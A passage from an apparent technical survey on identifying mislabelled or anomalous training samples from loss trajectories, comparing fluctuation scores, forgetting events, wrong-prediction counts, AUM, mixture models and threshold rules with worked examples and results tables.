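For TcnED and TranAD, most of the improvement came from PUMP, where the F1 scores rose by 13.3 and 14.5 points. The unfiltered scores on that dataset had standard deviations of 15.9 and 13.6 points between runs, so even these gains are uncertain. On SWaT, the filter made almost no difference to three of the four detectors. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest that the training data in SWaT and two other datasets contain few anomalies, and this may be why the results on these datasets differ so much from those with injected anomalies.

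They also used a more generous score, point-adjusted F1, which counts a whole anomalous stretch as found if the detector raises an alarm at any point in it. Li and colleagues had rejected this measure because even random scores can do well on it. The four changes are therefore hard to compare with the original results, but they suggest that the filter has little effect on ordinary benchmark data.

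Zhang, Xu and colleagues developed their own method because they considered loss values and loss changes too crude to separate anomalies from hard normal samples. The method also measures how much the model's parameters would respond to a small change in a sample's weight, and it adds copies of informative samples as well as removing suspect ones. With every detector, it raised the average F1 score by more than the loss filter did, with gains of 3 to 6 points. Removing samples contributed little to this gain, at least with TcnED, where the average fell by 0.9 points without the removal step and by 6.4 without the extra copies.

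In *RobustTSF*, Cheng, Wen and colleagues (2024) tried a related filter on forecasts of electricity use and road traffic. They ran only three trial epochs and used the standard deviation of the losses instead of their updates. The two scores can differ considerably. If a sample has losses of 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, its loss falls by 0.5 in every epoch after the first, so the standard deviation of those updates is zero, while the standard deviation of the losses is 0.56.

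They corrupted 10% or 30% of the training readings by adding a constant, adding random noise, or replacing readings with a fixed value, as if a sensor had failed. They gave the filter the true share of corrupted readings. At the best epoch, the filter reduced the average absolute error in 8 of 12 cases compared with ordinary training on squared errors. Compared with training on absolute errors, which give extreme values less weight, it helped in only 6 of 12. With 30% of the traffic readings replaced, the error was 0.446 with squared errors, 0.325 with the filter, and 0.295 with absolute errors and no filter.

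Cheng and colleagues say the results are mixed because, in forecasting, anomalies can occur in the input as well as the target. A normal reading may have a large loss because the readings just before it were corrupted. Their experiment is weak evidence about v, but it shows that a less sensitive loss can sometimes help more than a filter.

Some newer detectors tolerate contamination without removing any training samples. In *MLP-Mixer based Masked Autoencoders Are Effective, Explainable and Robust*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) injected six kinds of anomaly into their training sets, including real ones from the test sets, and report stable performance. Their model hides half of each input and reconstructs it from the rest. Its windows contain at least 1,024 readings, so an anomaly rarely fills one. *COMET* (2026) compares new readings with several stored examples, so a few contaminated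 examples have little influence on the score. It remained robust on four of five datasets with up to 25% of the training readings contaminated, although those anomalies were artificial and varied. Repeated copies of one fault, which probably made up much of the contamination in SWaT, would be a harder test.

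## Whether an oscillating loss marks a bad sample or a hard one

Some researchers treat fluctuation during training as a sign of a wrong label. Others find that a model's predictions consistently differ from wrong labels and that the fluctuating samples are mostly correctly labelled but hard, so removing them would waste useful data. The two sides often measure different quantities, which may be the loss, the probability of the given label, or whether the predicted class matches that label. Ranking the same samples by how much each quantity fluctuates can produce opposite orders.

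### Fluctuating predictions as a sign of wrong labels

Toneva and colleagues introduced the forgetting event in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2019). It occurs when the model predicts a sample's given label at one check but not at the next. They counted these events while training networks on CIFAR images. According to Daga and Ramu's summary in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026), the main result was that the networks never forgot a large share of the samples once they had learned them, and that removing those samples did not hurt accuracy.

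The model can only forget a label it has learned. If it always predicts "car" for a car labelled "truck", that sample has zero forgetting events, the same as an easy sample that the model learned in the first epoch and never forgot.

In *Self-Filtering* (2022), Wei, Sun and colleagues use almost the same event to choose training data. They store each sample's predicted classes for the last three epochs, and leave the sample out of the next epoch if an earlier prediction matches the given label and a later one doesn't. They expect predictions for correctly labelled samples near a class boundary to settle as the classifier improves, and those for mislabelled samples to keep changing. The filter starts after 10 of 75 epochs on CIFAR-10 and after 30 of 100 on CIFAR-100, so it mostly covers later epochs than a short trial run would.

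With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the F1 score of the kept data was 0.963 under pairwise noise and 0.969 under instance-dependent noise. F1 combines the share of kept samples that are correctly labelled with the share of correctly labelled samples that are kept. When Wei and colleagues replaced Co-teaching's small-loss selection with their rule, test accuracy rose by 1.7 to 5.1 percentage points in eight settings. Their evidence that the rule keeps boundary samples is weaker because it consists of two-dimensional plots in which most of the selected samples lie near the edge of their class.

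The published rule doesn't easily explain these results, because it keeps any mislabelled sample that the model never predicts as its given label. About 20,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels were wrong, and an F1 of 0.969 is possible only if the filter kept fewer than 2,000 of them. Under the published rule, more than nine in ten wrong labels would have to match the model's prediction and then stop matching it within three epochs. This is unlikely, especially as the network can't easily memorise the label of a sample it no longer trains on. Perhaps the program also excluded samples whose current prediction differed from the label. If so, much of the filtering that the paper attributes to fluctuation was probably due to steady disagreement between prediction and label.

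### Steady disagreement as a sign of wrong labels

In *Dataset Cartography* (2020), Swayamdipta and colleagues used text-classification data and reached a different conclusion. They recorded the model's probability for each sample's given label at every epoch. A sample's confidence is the average of those probabilities, and its variability is their standard deviation. They associated label errors with low confidence and low variability, and found samples with high variability useful for generalization.

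Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. If a probability has mean p over the epochs, its standard deviation can't exceed √(p(1−p)). This limit is 0.14 for a sample with a mean of 0.02 and 0.5 for one with a mean of 0.5. Label errors with very low confidence therefore can't have high variability in probability, however much their losses vary.

High variability doesn't require oscillation either. A probability that rises steadily throughout training also has high variability, because variability measures the spread of the values, whereas v measures the spread of their changes.

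In *Hard Sample Aware Noise Robust Learning for Histopathology Image Classification*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained networks on microscope images of tissue for 30 epochs and recorded the probability of the given label. They defined hard samples as correctly labelled samples whose mean probability fell below a cut-off. The absolute change in probability from one epoch to the next tended to be larger for hard samples than for mislabelled ones. They show this in a histogram but give no average difference.

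They also counted how often the probability crossed 0.5. Over the whole run, hard samples crossed it more often in both directions than mislabelled ones. Early in training, however, mislabelled samples tended to have more downward crossings and hard samples more upward ones, and later the pattern reversed. This is probably because a two-class network starts near 0.5 for every sample. The probability of a wrong label falls as the network learns the classes, then rises again as it memorises the samples. An early forgetting event may therefore be part of a single long decline.

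How much a mislabelled sample fluctuates also depends on its position. Zhu and colleagues found that mislabelled samples deep inside another class had steady, low probabilities late in training, because the many correctly labelled samples around them pushed the model away from the wrong label. Mislabelled samples near a boundary behaved much like hard ones, so fluctuation is least informative there, where the true class is hardest to decide.

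A small network trained on whole probability trajectories distinguished hard samples from mislabelled ones. On one two-class dataset with randomly flipped labels, its accuracy was 98% at a noise rate of 10% and 90% at 40%. Always answering "mislabelled" would have scored at most about 67%. But the network could use the level and timing of the probabilities as well as their fluctuation, so this result doesn't show that fluctuation alone is enough to tell the two apart.

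### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

Three invented samples show how much the choice of measure matters. The model initially assigns each sample's given label a probability of 0.1, as in a ten-class problem, and predicts that label only when its probability is above 0.5.

| Sample | Probability of given label, epochs 1 to 5 | m | v | Standard deviation of probability | Forgetting events | Wrong predictions |
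|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled, not memorised | 0.05, 0.002, 0.03, 0.001, 0.02 | 4.71 | 2.76 | 0.02 | 0 | 5 |
| Mislabelled, partly memorised | 0.05, 0.6, 0.1, 0.7, 0.3 | 1.47 | 1.68 | 0.26 | 2 | 3 |
| Hard, correct | 0.3, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 1 | 2 |

The first sample has the largest v but the smallest variability in probability. It has no forgetting events because its predicted class never matches the given label. Its loss still jumps because the logarithm magnifies changes between very small probabilities. For example, a rise in probability from 0.002 to 0.03 lowers the loss by 2.71. For small changes, the change in loss is roughly the change in probability divided by the probability.

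The same label errors can therefore have the low variability that *Dataset Cartography* found and still have a large v. The histopathology result doesn't settle the question for v either, because it also concerns changes in probability. Neither study measured the standard deviation of loss updates. An engineer can convert the recorded losses back to probabilities with e^(−loss) to see whether a large v comes from real changes of prediction or from tiny probabilities.

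### Counting wrong predictions

In *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid the loss's fluctuations by counting "wrong events", the epochs in which the predicted class differs from the given label. Pickler and colleagues found that this count detected pairwise noise about as well as the margin did.

The argument for the count has three steps:

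1. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so one changed prediction can raise a sample's loss by any amount.
2. The count can rise by at most one per epoch, so each new epoch matters less as training continues.
3. Late in training, the model has fitted most samples and their losses are close to zero. If it then forgets one of them, the loss jumps, so the variance of the loss should grow.

The printed proof of the second step wrongly gives 1/T as the largest relative increase in the count after T epochs. If a sample has one wrong prediction in ten epochs and the next is also wrong, the count doubles. The bound does hold for the count divided by the number of epochs, which can change by at most 1/(T+1). The third step is an assumption. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues support it with measurements on two networks, in which the losses kept making large jumps while changes in the count shrank.

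Their experiments show the practical difference. They took a network pre-trained on other images and trained it on CIFAR-100 for one to eight epochs, then used each score to weight the samples for six more epochs. The table gives the final test accuracy in percent.

| Noise | Score | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 60% | Latest loss | 80.2 | 81.1 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
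| Uniform, 60% | Wrong-prediction count | 80.2 | 80.9 | 80.4 | 79.6 |
| Uniform, 60% | Forgetting events | none yet | 65.8 | 71.9 | 75.8 |
| Instance-dependent, 40% | Latest loss | 78.2 | 76.9 | 74.6 | 68.8 |
| Instance-dependent, 40% | Wrong-prediction count | 82.7 | 83.6 | 82.6 | 81.5 |
| Instance-dependent, 40% | Forgetting events | none yet | 67.0 | 73.2 | 81.7 |

Forgetting events were a poor score after two epochs, because few samples had yet been learned and then forgotten. After eight epochs, they were as useful under instance-dependent noise as the wrong-prediction count. This pre-trained network memorised quickly, so the epoch numbers won't carry over to one trained from scratch.

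Beating the latest loss is a weak test of m, because m also averages out fluctuations. In a separate comparison, summing the losses over the epochs gave 60% to 73% of the count's accuracy gain over the latest loss. The count was still more accurate than the sum, by 1.1 points under uniform noise, 2.4 under asymmetric noise and 4.3 under instance-dependent noise. Most of the improvement therefore comes from accumulating over epochs, and the rest comes from ignoring the size of the loss.

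The same reasoning shows that one bad epoch can make a well-learned sample look highly unstable when measured by v. Suppose a correct sample has a given-label probability of 0.999 in every epoch of a ten-epoch trial except one, when it drops to 0.01. Setting the first update to zero, to leave out the untrained model's loss, gives an m of only 0.46 but a v of 2.06. The engineer can reduce this effect by clamping the losses before computing v and by ending the trial before most losses approach zero.

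### Persistent and mixed disagreement

In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) separated hard samples from mislabelled ones in medical images by whether the model's predictions differed from the label in a single lapse or for most of training. They began with entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the classes. Entropy fell steadily for most correct samples and stayed high for most mislabelled ones. But it could not distinguish a hard sample from a mislabelled one. A correctly labelled mole and a mole labelled "melanoma" had nearly identical entropy curves.

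They then checked whether the predicted class matched the given label at each epoch. Easy samples usually matched throughout training, mislabelled ones usually disagreed throughout, and hard ones showed a mixture. Their score combines this pattern with entropy:

1. At each epoch, compute the entropy of the predicted probabilities.
2. Give it a plus sign if the predicted class matches the given label, and a minus sign if it doesn't.
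3. Add the signed values over all 150 epochs.
4. Flag samples with low totals.

A hard sample that the model first gets wrong and later gets right has negative values followed by positive ones, which partly cancel. A mislabelled sample that the model never fits has only negative values.

The sign improved detection on all three main datasets and at every noise rate from 10% to 50%. On images of prostate tissue with half the labels wrong, F1 was 81.9% with the sign and 65.9% without it. Flagging every sample would have given 66.7%, so unsigned entropy didn't help there, at least with the threshold used. Even the signed score flagged between 14% and 26% of the correct samples in each class, so persistent and mixed disagreement overlap considerably.

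It isn't clear how much entropy itself contributes. In a two-class problem, the signed entropy is −0.06 if the model gives another class a probability of 0.99, and −0.67 if it gives that class 0.6. The score therefore treats a confident prediction against the label as weaker evidence than an uncertain one. Li, Zheng and colleagues did not compare their score with a plain count of wrong predictions, which would have shown whether the sign alone was enough.

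They recommend using the full training run, but their results show that the early epochs contain most of the information. On the same prostate images, the first 50 epochs alone gave an F1 of 75.3%, while five later 50-epoch windows gave between 49.9% and 56.8%. They did not test just five or ten epochs, which might be too few to distinguish a mislabelled sample from a hard one that the model will soon learn.

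### Whether the patterns repeat between runs

If a sample fluctuates only because of the random order of the batches, we can learn little about the sample itself from its v. To test how far such patterns repeat, Daga and Ramu trained networks with ten random seeds on the same training images. They used two pre-trained networks and two datasets, one of retinal scans and one of bird photographs, and checked every prediction in a separate pass after each epoch.

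The rank correlation between two runs' forgetting-event counts ranged from 0.37 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The epoch at which the network first learned a sample was more repeatable, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.72. An earlier version of the study reported almost no repeatability for forgetting because it matched samples by their position in the training list, and different runs used different lists. Matching samples by image removed the error.

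A correlation of 0.37 is too low to trust one run's ranking of individual samples. If each count consists of a stable part and independent noise, averaging over four runs would raise the correlation between two such averages to about 0.70, but would require four times as much training. The choice of network also matters. A forgetting score fitted to each sample's predictions had correlations of 0.37 to 0.59 between runs of the same network, but only 0.19 to 0.30 between the two different networks.

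Among samples that the networks forgot at least once, the chance of forgetting a learned sample in any epoch was 2% to 5%, while the chance of relearning a forgotten one was 47% to 70%. Most lapses were therefore short, like the single drop to 0.01 in the earlier example. Daga and Ramu did not study label errors or v, so their experiment shows only that the tendency to be forgotten depends partly on the sample, not that a sample with this tendency is bad.

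### Reading m and v together

For a classifier, the evidence supports interpreting the two scores as follows. "Low" and "high" are relative to other samples with the same given label, and v is most useful if you subtract each epoch's average loss first.

| m | v | Likely samples | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy correct samples, and wrong labels common enough for the model to learn as a pattern | Strong for easy samples, good for repeated errors |
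| Low | High | Hard correct samples that the model forgets and relearns, and mislabelled samples that it memorises early | Moderate for hard samples, but mostly from probabilities and predictions |
| High | Low | Mislabelled samples with steady disagreement, outliers, and correct samples that the model has not yet learned | Good for steady disagreement, weaker for a low v |
| High | High | Mislabelled samples with tiny, changing probabilities or partial memorization, and very hard samples | Good that a high m is suspicious, weak that a high v adds to the suspicion |

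Samples with low m and high v matter most in practice, because a filter that uses m alone would keep them and the combined filter of Li, Feng and colleagues would discard them. In classification, many of them are probably hard samples worth keeping. *Self-Filtering* is the main evidence for treating them as mislabelled, but its published rule doesn't fully account for its results. Inspecting a sample is therefore a better response to a high v alone than deleting it.

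When m is high, a low v should not make a sample less suspect, because the label may be wrong and the model's prediction may differ from it in every epoch. Counting the epochs in which the prediction differs from the label helps, since a sample with ten such epochs out of ten is more suspect than one with five, even if their mean losses are similar. But the count can't distinguish a mislabelled sample from a correctly labelled one that the model would learn only in epoch 15.

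### Why unlabelled time series may differ

In classification, a model's predictions can steadily contradict a wrong label because other samples push the model towards another class. An abnormal window of sensor readings has no such alternative class, so training on normal windows may improve its reconstruction in one epoch and worsen it in the next. Oscillation could therefore be a better sign of abnormality in time series than of mislabelling in classification.

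However, v may be high just because the reconstruction error is large. Dividing each update by the sample's average loss would help separate oscillation from the size of the loss, but it would magnify small fluctuations in windows that the model reconstructs almost perfectly.

Discarding hard samples may also do less harm in time series, where normal patterns often repeat, but the filter could still remove a rare normal event, such as the yearly shutdown of a pump. Li, Feng and colleagues found that v caught many injected anomalies that m missed, which supports using v to find anomalies of that kind. They did not compare the v of abnormal windows with that of rare normal ones, so it is unclear how many rare normal windows v would flag.

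## Choosing the threshold

To turn a ranking by m or v into a list of flagged samples, the engineer must pick a cut-off. The simplest rule is to flag a fixed share of the data. The engineer can also base the cut-off on an estimate of the noise rate, or place it where the losses begin to resemble those of mislabelled samples.

### The quantile rule

Li and colleagues flag a sample if either score lies above that score's 1 − τ quantile:

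m(x) > Q_m(1 − τ) or v(x) > Q_v(1 − τ)

With 10,000 samples and a removal share τ of 0.2, Q_m(0.8) is roughly the 8,000th smallest mean loss, so mean loss flags the 2,000 samples with larger values. The removal share is meant to be an upper bound on the noise rate. Li and colleagues say anomalies seldom exceed 15% of real datasets, but cite no evidence. For labelled images, their τ of 0.2 can be far too low, since about 38% of the labels in Clothing1M are wrong.

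Together, the two scores remove between τ and 2τ of the data, depending on how many samples they both flag. If they were independent, they would remove 1 − (1 − τ)², which is 36% at τ = 0.2. To discard 20% in total with independent scores, the engineer would set τ to 1 − √0.8, or about 0.106.

For a single score and a noise rate e,

precision = coverage × e / τ

Coverage can't exceed 1, so precision can't exceed e/τ, however good the score is. The table applies this to 10,000 samples. The first row uses the 96.33% coverage that mean loss reached with an autoencoder on SWaT at 6% contamination.

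| Bad samples | τ | Flagged: bad / good | Precision | Bad samples left in the kept data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.20 | 578 / 1,422 | 29% | 22 of 8,000 (0.3%) |
| 600 | 0.06 | 450 / 150 (assumed) | 75% | 150 of 9,400 (1.6%) |
| 3,000 | 0.20 | at most 2,000 / at least 0 | at most 100% | at least 1,000 of 8,000 (12.5%) |

In the first row, even a perfect score would have a precision of 30%, because the rule flags 2,000 samples and only 600 are bad. It would also flag about 15% of the good samples.

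Li and colleagues did not test other values of τ, so the second row assumes that 450 of the 600 samples with the largest mean losses are bad. Under that assumption, raising τ from 0.06 to 0.20 catches another 128 bad samples and discards another 1,272 good ones, about ten for each bad one. Discarding that many good samples may be acceptable for sensor readings that repeat every day, but less so for a small set of medical images.

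In the third row, the noise rate is higher than τ, so even a perfect score misses a third of the bad samples. On clean data, a fixed quantile discards only good samples, 2,000 of them at τ = 0.2.

### Estimating the noise rate

The most direct way to set k, the number of samples to flag, is to estimate the share of bad samples by checking a random selection by hand, as Huang and colleagues suggest for O2U-Net. If a share p of n checked samples is bad, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For example, if 12 of 200 checked samples are bad, the estimate is 6% with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7% to 9.3%.

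If 200 checks put the noise rate between 2.7% and 9.3%, a set of 10,000 has 270 to 930 bad samples. Suppose the true number is 600. Flagging 270 samples would then find at most 45% of the bad ones, while if 930 were flagged, at most 65% of them would be bad. The upper end is safer when good samples are plentiful. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many checks, or 800. The checked samples must come from the whole dataset, because taking them from the top of the ranking would greatly overstate the noise rate.

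In *Learning from Noisy Labels via Dynamic Loss Thresholding*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2021) estimate the rate without any checking. They subtract each sample's loss at epoch 300 from its loss at epoch 30. Mislabelled samples show a large drop, because the network has memorised them in between. A mixture of two bell-shaped distributions then divides the samples into those with small and large drops, and the share with large drops is the estimate. (The printed formula calls this second group "clean", apparently by mistake.)

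| Uniform noise, nominal rate | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate, CIFAR-10 | 21.6% | 31.8% | 40.9% | 49.5% | 59.1% |
| Estimate, CIFAR-100 | 25.3% | 31.5% | 39.8% | 47.8% | 56.6% |

The estimates are slightly less accurate than they look, because Yang and colleagues drew the replacement labels from all classes, including the correct one. A nominal 20% on CIFAR-10 therefore leaves only about 18% of the labels wrong. The CIFAR-10 estimates are 3.6 to 5.1 percentage points higher than the actual share of wrong labels. Correctly labelled samples that the network learns only after epoch 30 also show a large drop, which may explain the overestimate on CIFAR-100 at 20%. The method needs a full training run, and the paper reports estimates only for uniform noise.

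### Quotas for each class

A single cut-off for the whole dataset removes too many samples from classes with naturally large losses. Gui and colleagues instead set a quota for each class. If class i has a noise rate of η, they keep at most this share of the samples with that label:

share kept = max{1 − (1 + β)η, (1 − β)(1 − η)}

The safety margin β is 0.2 by default. At a noise rate of 0.2, the first expression gives 0.76 and the second 0.64, so the quota is 76%, slightly less than the 80% of labels that are correct. The second expression sets the quota when the noise rate exceeds 0.5. Without it, the quota would reach zero at a noise rate of 0.83, even though a sixth of the labels would still be correct.

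Quotas can distort the balance between classes. Suppose two of ten equally common classes have 1,000 samples each, one with no errors and the other with a noise rate of 0.4. Their quotas are 1,000 and 520. If no other class has a smaller quota, full balance would mean keeping 520 samples of each class. Gui and colleagues compromise with a limit halfway between 520 and 1,000, so they keep 760 samples of the clean class. The filter discards the other 240 correctly labelled samples only to improve balance.

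The method requires the noise rate of every class and the true proportions of the classes. Estimating the noise rates by checking 200 samples per class would take 20,000 checks for CIFAR-100. On a 50-class subset of WebVision, Gui and colleagues instead applied the overall noise rate of 20% to every class and kept 76% of each. Test accuracy was 65.64%, compared with 58.24% for ordinary training and 63.58% for Co-teaching. But keeping the same share of every class works badly when noise rates differ. If half the labels in a class are wrong and 76% of its samples are kept, at least 34% of the kept samples are mislabelled.

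A quota can also discard too much data. On CIFAR-100 with 40% pairwise noise, a competing method that kept more data reached 54.37% accuracy, compared with 53.62% for the quotas. Gui and colleagues attribute their lower result to selecting fewer samples.

### Quantiles of recent losses

Some methods filter during training instead of after a trial run, so they need a threshold before the epoch ends. Co-teaching discards a fixed share of every mini-batch, but the number of wrong labels varies from batch to batch. At a noise rate of 20%, a batch of 128 contains 26 wrong labels on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5.

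Yang and colleagues compare each sample's loss with a threshold computed from a pool larger than one batch. For a noise rate w, the threshold is the 1 − w quantile of either all losses in the previous epoch or the losses in the last 200 batches, which is about half an epoch on CIFAR-10. The method can therefore drop more samples from a batch with many wrong labels than from a batch with few. It trains on all the data for the first 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 and the first 30 on CIFAR-100, then gradually reduces the share of samples kept from 100% to 1 − w.

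The window of recent batches usually did slightly better than the previous epoch, probably because losses from a whole epoch ago come from an outdated model. On CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise, the best test accuracy was 68.0% with the window and 66.7% with the previous epoch. On Clothing1M the previous epoch did better, with 74.04% against 73.58% for the window. Both Clothing1M results were below the published figure for a rival method, and Yang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to instance-dependent errors in the data.

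After a trial run, all the losses are available at once, so a moving threshold has no advantage over the ordinary quantile rule. Both methods require the noise rate.

### Losses expected under random labels

Song, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and On-the-fly Dataset Denoising for Image Classification*, avoid estimating the noise rate. They calculate how large the losses would be if the labels were random, and flag samples whose losses are at least that large. The calculation uses only the network's last layer:

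1. Draw random numbers from a standard normal distribution, one for each input to the last layer, and replace negative values with zero.
2. Pass them through the last layer to get a score y(i) for every class i.
3. Pick a class k at random, and compute the cross-entropy loss −y(k) + ln Σ exp(y(i)).
4. Repeat many times, and take the pth percentile of the simulated losses as the threshold.

With p = 10, about 90% of randomly labelled samples should lie above the threshold, whatever their share of the data. Song and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by replacing some labels with random ones. The table shows the percentage of the training set that the rule discarded.

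| Percentile p | No labels replaced | 20% replaced | 40% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 23.8 | 44.1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 20.8 | 40.2 |
| 30 | 1.1 | 19.2 | 36.2 |
| 50 | 0.7 | 17.5 | 27.6 |
| 80 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

At p = 10, the share discarded follows the noise rate closely. The simulation is less accurate at higher percentiles. At p = 80, a fifth of the randomly labelled samples should have losses above the threshold. With 20% of the labels replaced, that would be 4% of the data, but the rule discarded only 0.7%. The real losses are evidently less spread out than the simulated ones. At noise rates from 1% to 40% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, coverage was about 84% to 88% and precision 88% to 92%.

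Filtering raised ImageNet accuracy from 61.2% to 74.8% when 40% of the labels were replaced, and left it at 78.7% when none were. On CIFAR, Song and colleagues filtered after 75 of 200 epochs, while the learning rate was still high, and then continued training the same network.

Realistic errors are harder for this rule to catch, because they have smaller losses than random labels. On WebVision with p = 30, the rule removed 9.3% of the samples. If about 20% of the labels are wrong, it caught at most 47% of the wrong ones, although accuracy still rose from 69.7% to 74.6%. The rule is also likely to work poorly when there are few classes. In a two-class problem, a random label matches the class the model predicts half the time, so the 10th percentile would probably fall among the losses of correct samples.

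### Deliberately mislabelled samples

An engineer can also measure what wrong labels look like by adding some. The method in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* scores each sample by its average margin, which the paper abbreviates to AUM. The threshold comes from samples with a label that is certainly wrong:

1. Add an imaginary class to the c real ones, and move N/(c + 1) of the N training samples into it. The new class is then about as large as an average real one.
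2. Train until just before the first cut in the learning rate, and compute every sample's AUM.
3. Find the 99th percentile of AUM among the samples in the imaginary class.
4. Flag every other sample whose AUM is at or below that value.
5. Repeat with a different selection, so that the samples moved in the first run also get a score.

Random labels from the real classes would be less reliable, because some would accidentally correct an existing error. The two short runs together take about as much compute as training one network normally.

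The table shows the share of samples removed and the test error before and after removal, with no artificial noise added.

| Dataset | Removed | Error, all data | Error, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVision, 50 classes | 17.8% | 21.4% | 19.8% |
| Clothing1M, 100,000 images | 16.7% | 35.8% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0% | 33.0% | 31.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| ImageNet | 2.7% | 24.2% | 24.4% |

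The rule removes much more from the web-scraped sets than from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, without any estimate of the noise rate. On CIFAR-100, removing either more or fewer samples in order of AUM gave a higher error, so the threshold was close to the best possible. The choice of percentile hardly mattered, since using the 90th instead of the 99th changed the test error by only a relative 4%. On the full Clothing1M set, however, the rule removed only 10.7% of the images, although about 38% of the labels are wrong, so it must have missed most of the mislabelled images.

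The threshold fails when wrong labels are concentrated in one class. Suppose an ideal model has ten real classes and an imaginary label that is a tenth as common as all the real labels together. Under uniform noise, a bird might have the label "bird" with probability 0.64 and each wrong label with probability 0.04. A mislabelled bird then has a margin of ln(0.04/0.64) = −2.77, below the ln(0.1/0.64) = −1.86 of a bird in the imaginary class, so the rule flags it. If instead 40% of birds are labelled "dog" and the rest "bird", a mislabelled bird has a margin of ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, above the −1.79 of a bird in the imaginary class, and the rule misses it.

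The experiments match this prediction at 40% pairwise noise on CIFAR-10, where cleaning reduced the test error only from 43.7% to 41.3%. Removing exactly the wrong labels would have reduced it to 10.8%. At 20% noise, the rule reduced the error from 23.7% to 10.3%, although the same calculation predicts failure there too. The 99th percentile is higher than the typical margin in the imaginary class, so the rule can still remove mislabelled samples whose margins are slightly above that typical value. A network in early training also doesn't behave like the ideal model assumed in the calculation.

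### Fitting two groups to the losses

If good and bad samples form two overlapping humps in a histogram of losses, a mixture model can separate them. It describes the density of the losses as

p(ℓ) = (1 − π) f₁(ℓ) + π f₂(ℓ)

where f₁ is the low-loss component, f₂ the high-loss component, and π the share of samples in the second. The fitting program alternates between computing each sample's probability of belonging to each component and updating the components to match. The engineer typically flags samples that more probably belong to f₂, and π serves as an estimate of the noise rate.

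Arazo, Ortego and colleagues introduced this approach in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (2019), using beta distributions, which can be skewed. DivideMix (2020), which trains two networks together, uses two Gaussian (bell-shaped) components.

Suppose the low-loss component has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the high-loss component has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6. If 20% of the samples are bad, the cut-off is 1.34, the loss at which a sample is equally likely to belong to either component. If only 1% are bad, the cut-off rises to 1.58, because a sample with a loss between the two means is then more likely to be good. The rule therefore adapts to the noise rate if the fit is right.

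A two-component mixture always fits two groups, even to clean data, where the second group may consist of hard samples. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* reports that Arazo and colleagues' method removed 15.5% of CIFAR-10, a mostly clean dataset, but only 4.6% of the much noisier WebVision subset. Their method also blends the given labels with the model's predictions during training, which changes the losses and may partly explain these results. Both the beta and the Gaussian versions missed many wrong labels under pairwise noise of 30% to 40%. These tests used losses from the last of 150 epochs, and mean losses might have separated the groups better.

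Yang and colleagues replaced the mixture in DivideMix with their quantile rule and left most of the method unchanged. With 20% uniform noise, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 80.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 96.1% to 96.5% on CIFAR-10. At 80% noise, it rose by 0.6 points on CIFAR-100 and did not change on CIFAR-10. However, the quantile rule needs the noise rate as an input, which the mixture estimates from the losses.

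### Adaptive rules for anomaly detectors

Anomaly detectors often assume a fixed contamination of 10%. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection with Adaptive and Aggressive Rejection for Contaminated Training Data*, compute new thresholds for every mini-batch instead. One of these uses the median loss and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the losses from their median:

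upper threshold = median + 3.5 × MAD / 0.6745

Extreme losses barely affect the median or the median absolute deviation (MAD). With a median reconstruction error of 0.020 and a MAD of 0.005, the threshold is 0.046. For the first 15 epochs, the model trains only on samples whose error is below this threshold.

After that, a lower threshold also applies. It is either the loss at which the densities of two fitted Gaussian components cross or the mean of the normal component plus 2.5 standard deviations, whichever is larger. Samples between the lower and upper thresholds keep a tenth of their usual weight in training. In the example with humps at 0.5 and 2.5, the two values are 1.23 and 1.25. The crossing point doesn't depend on how many samples each component contains, so it stays at 1.23 even when almost all the data are normal. The second value keeps the threshold high enough to avoid down-weighting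 too many clean samples.

Lee and colleagues compared the rules on two sets of small images, treating one class as normal and the others as anomalies. The table shows their AUROC scores, averaged over both datasets and three kinds of detector.

| Rule | Clean training data | 20% contamination |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.914 | 0.793 |
| Discard 10% of each batch | 0.911 | 0.817 |
| Discard 20% of each batch | 0.890 | 0.838 |
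| Median and MAD only | 0.913 | 0.813 |
| Full adaptive rule | 0.910 | 0.840 |

At 20% contamination, the adaptive rule was no better in practice than discarding the correct share of samples, but it did much less damage to detectors trained on clean data.

They also found that discarding 5 to 10 percentage points more than the true contamination improved detection. With one digit as the normal class and 10% contamination, AUROC was 0.928 when they discarded 10% and 0.936 when they discarded 20%. Normal and abnormal losses overlap, so discarding only as many samples as there are anomalies leaves some anomalies behind. This supports treating τ as an upper bound, although the gain is small and comes from a dataset with thousands of similar normal images.

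The median rule would need to be adjusted for a classifier, because the cross-entropy losses of correct samples cluster near zero with a long tail. With a median of 0.05 and a MAD of 0.04, the threshold would be 0.26, and the rule would flag every sample whose given label has a probability below 77%.

### Filtering inside gradient descent

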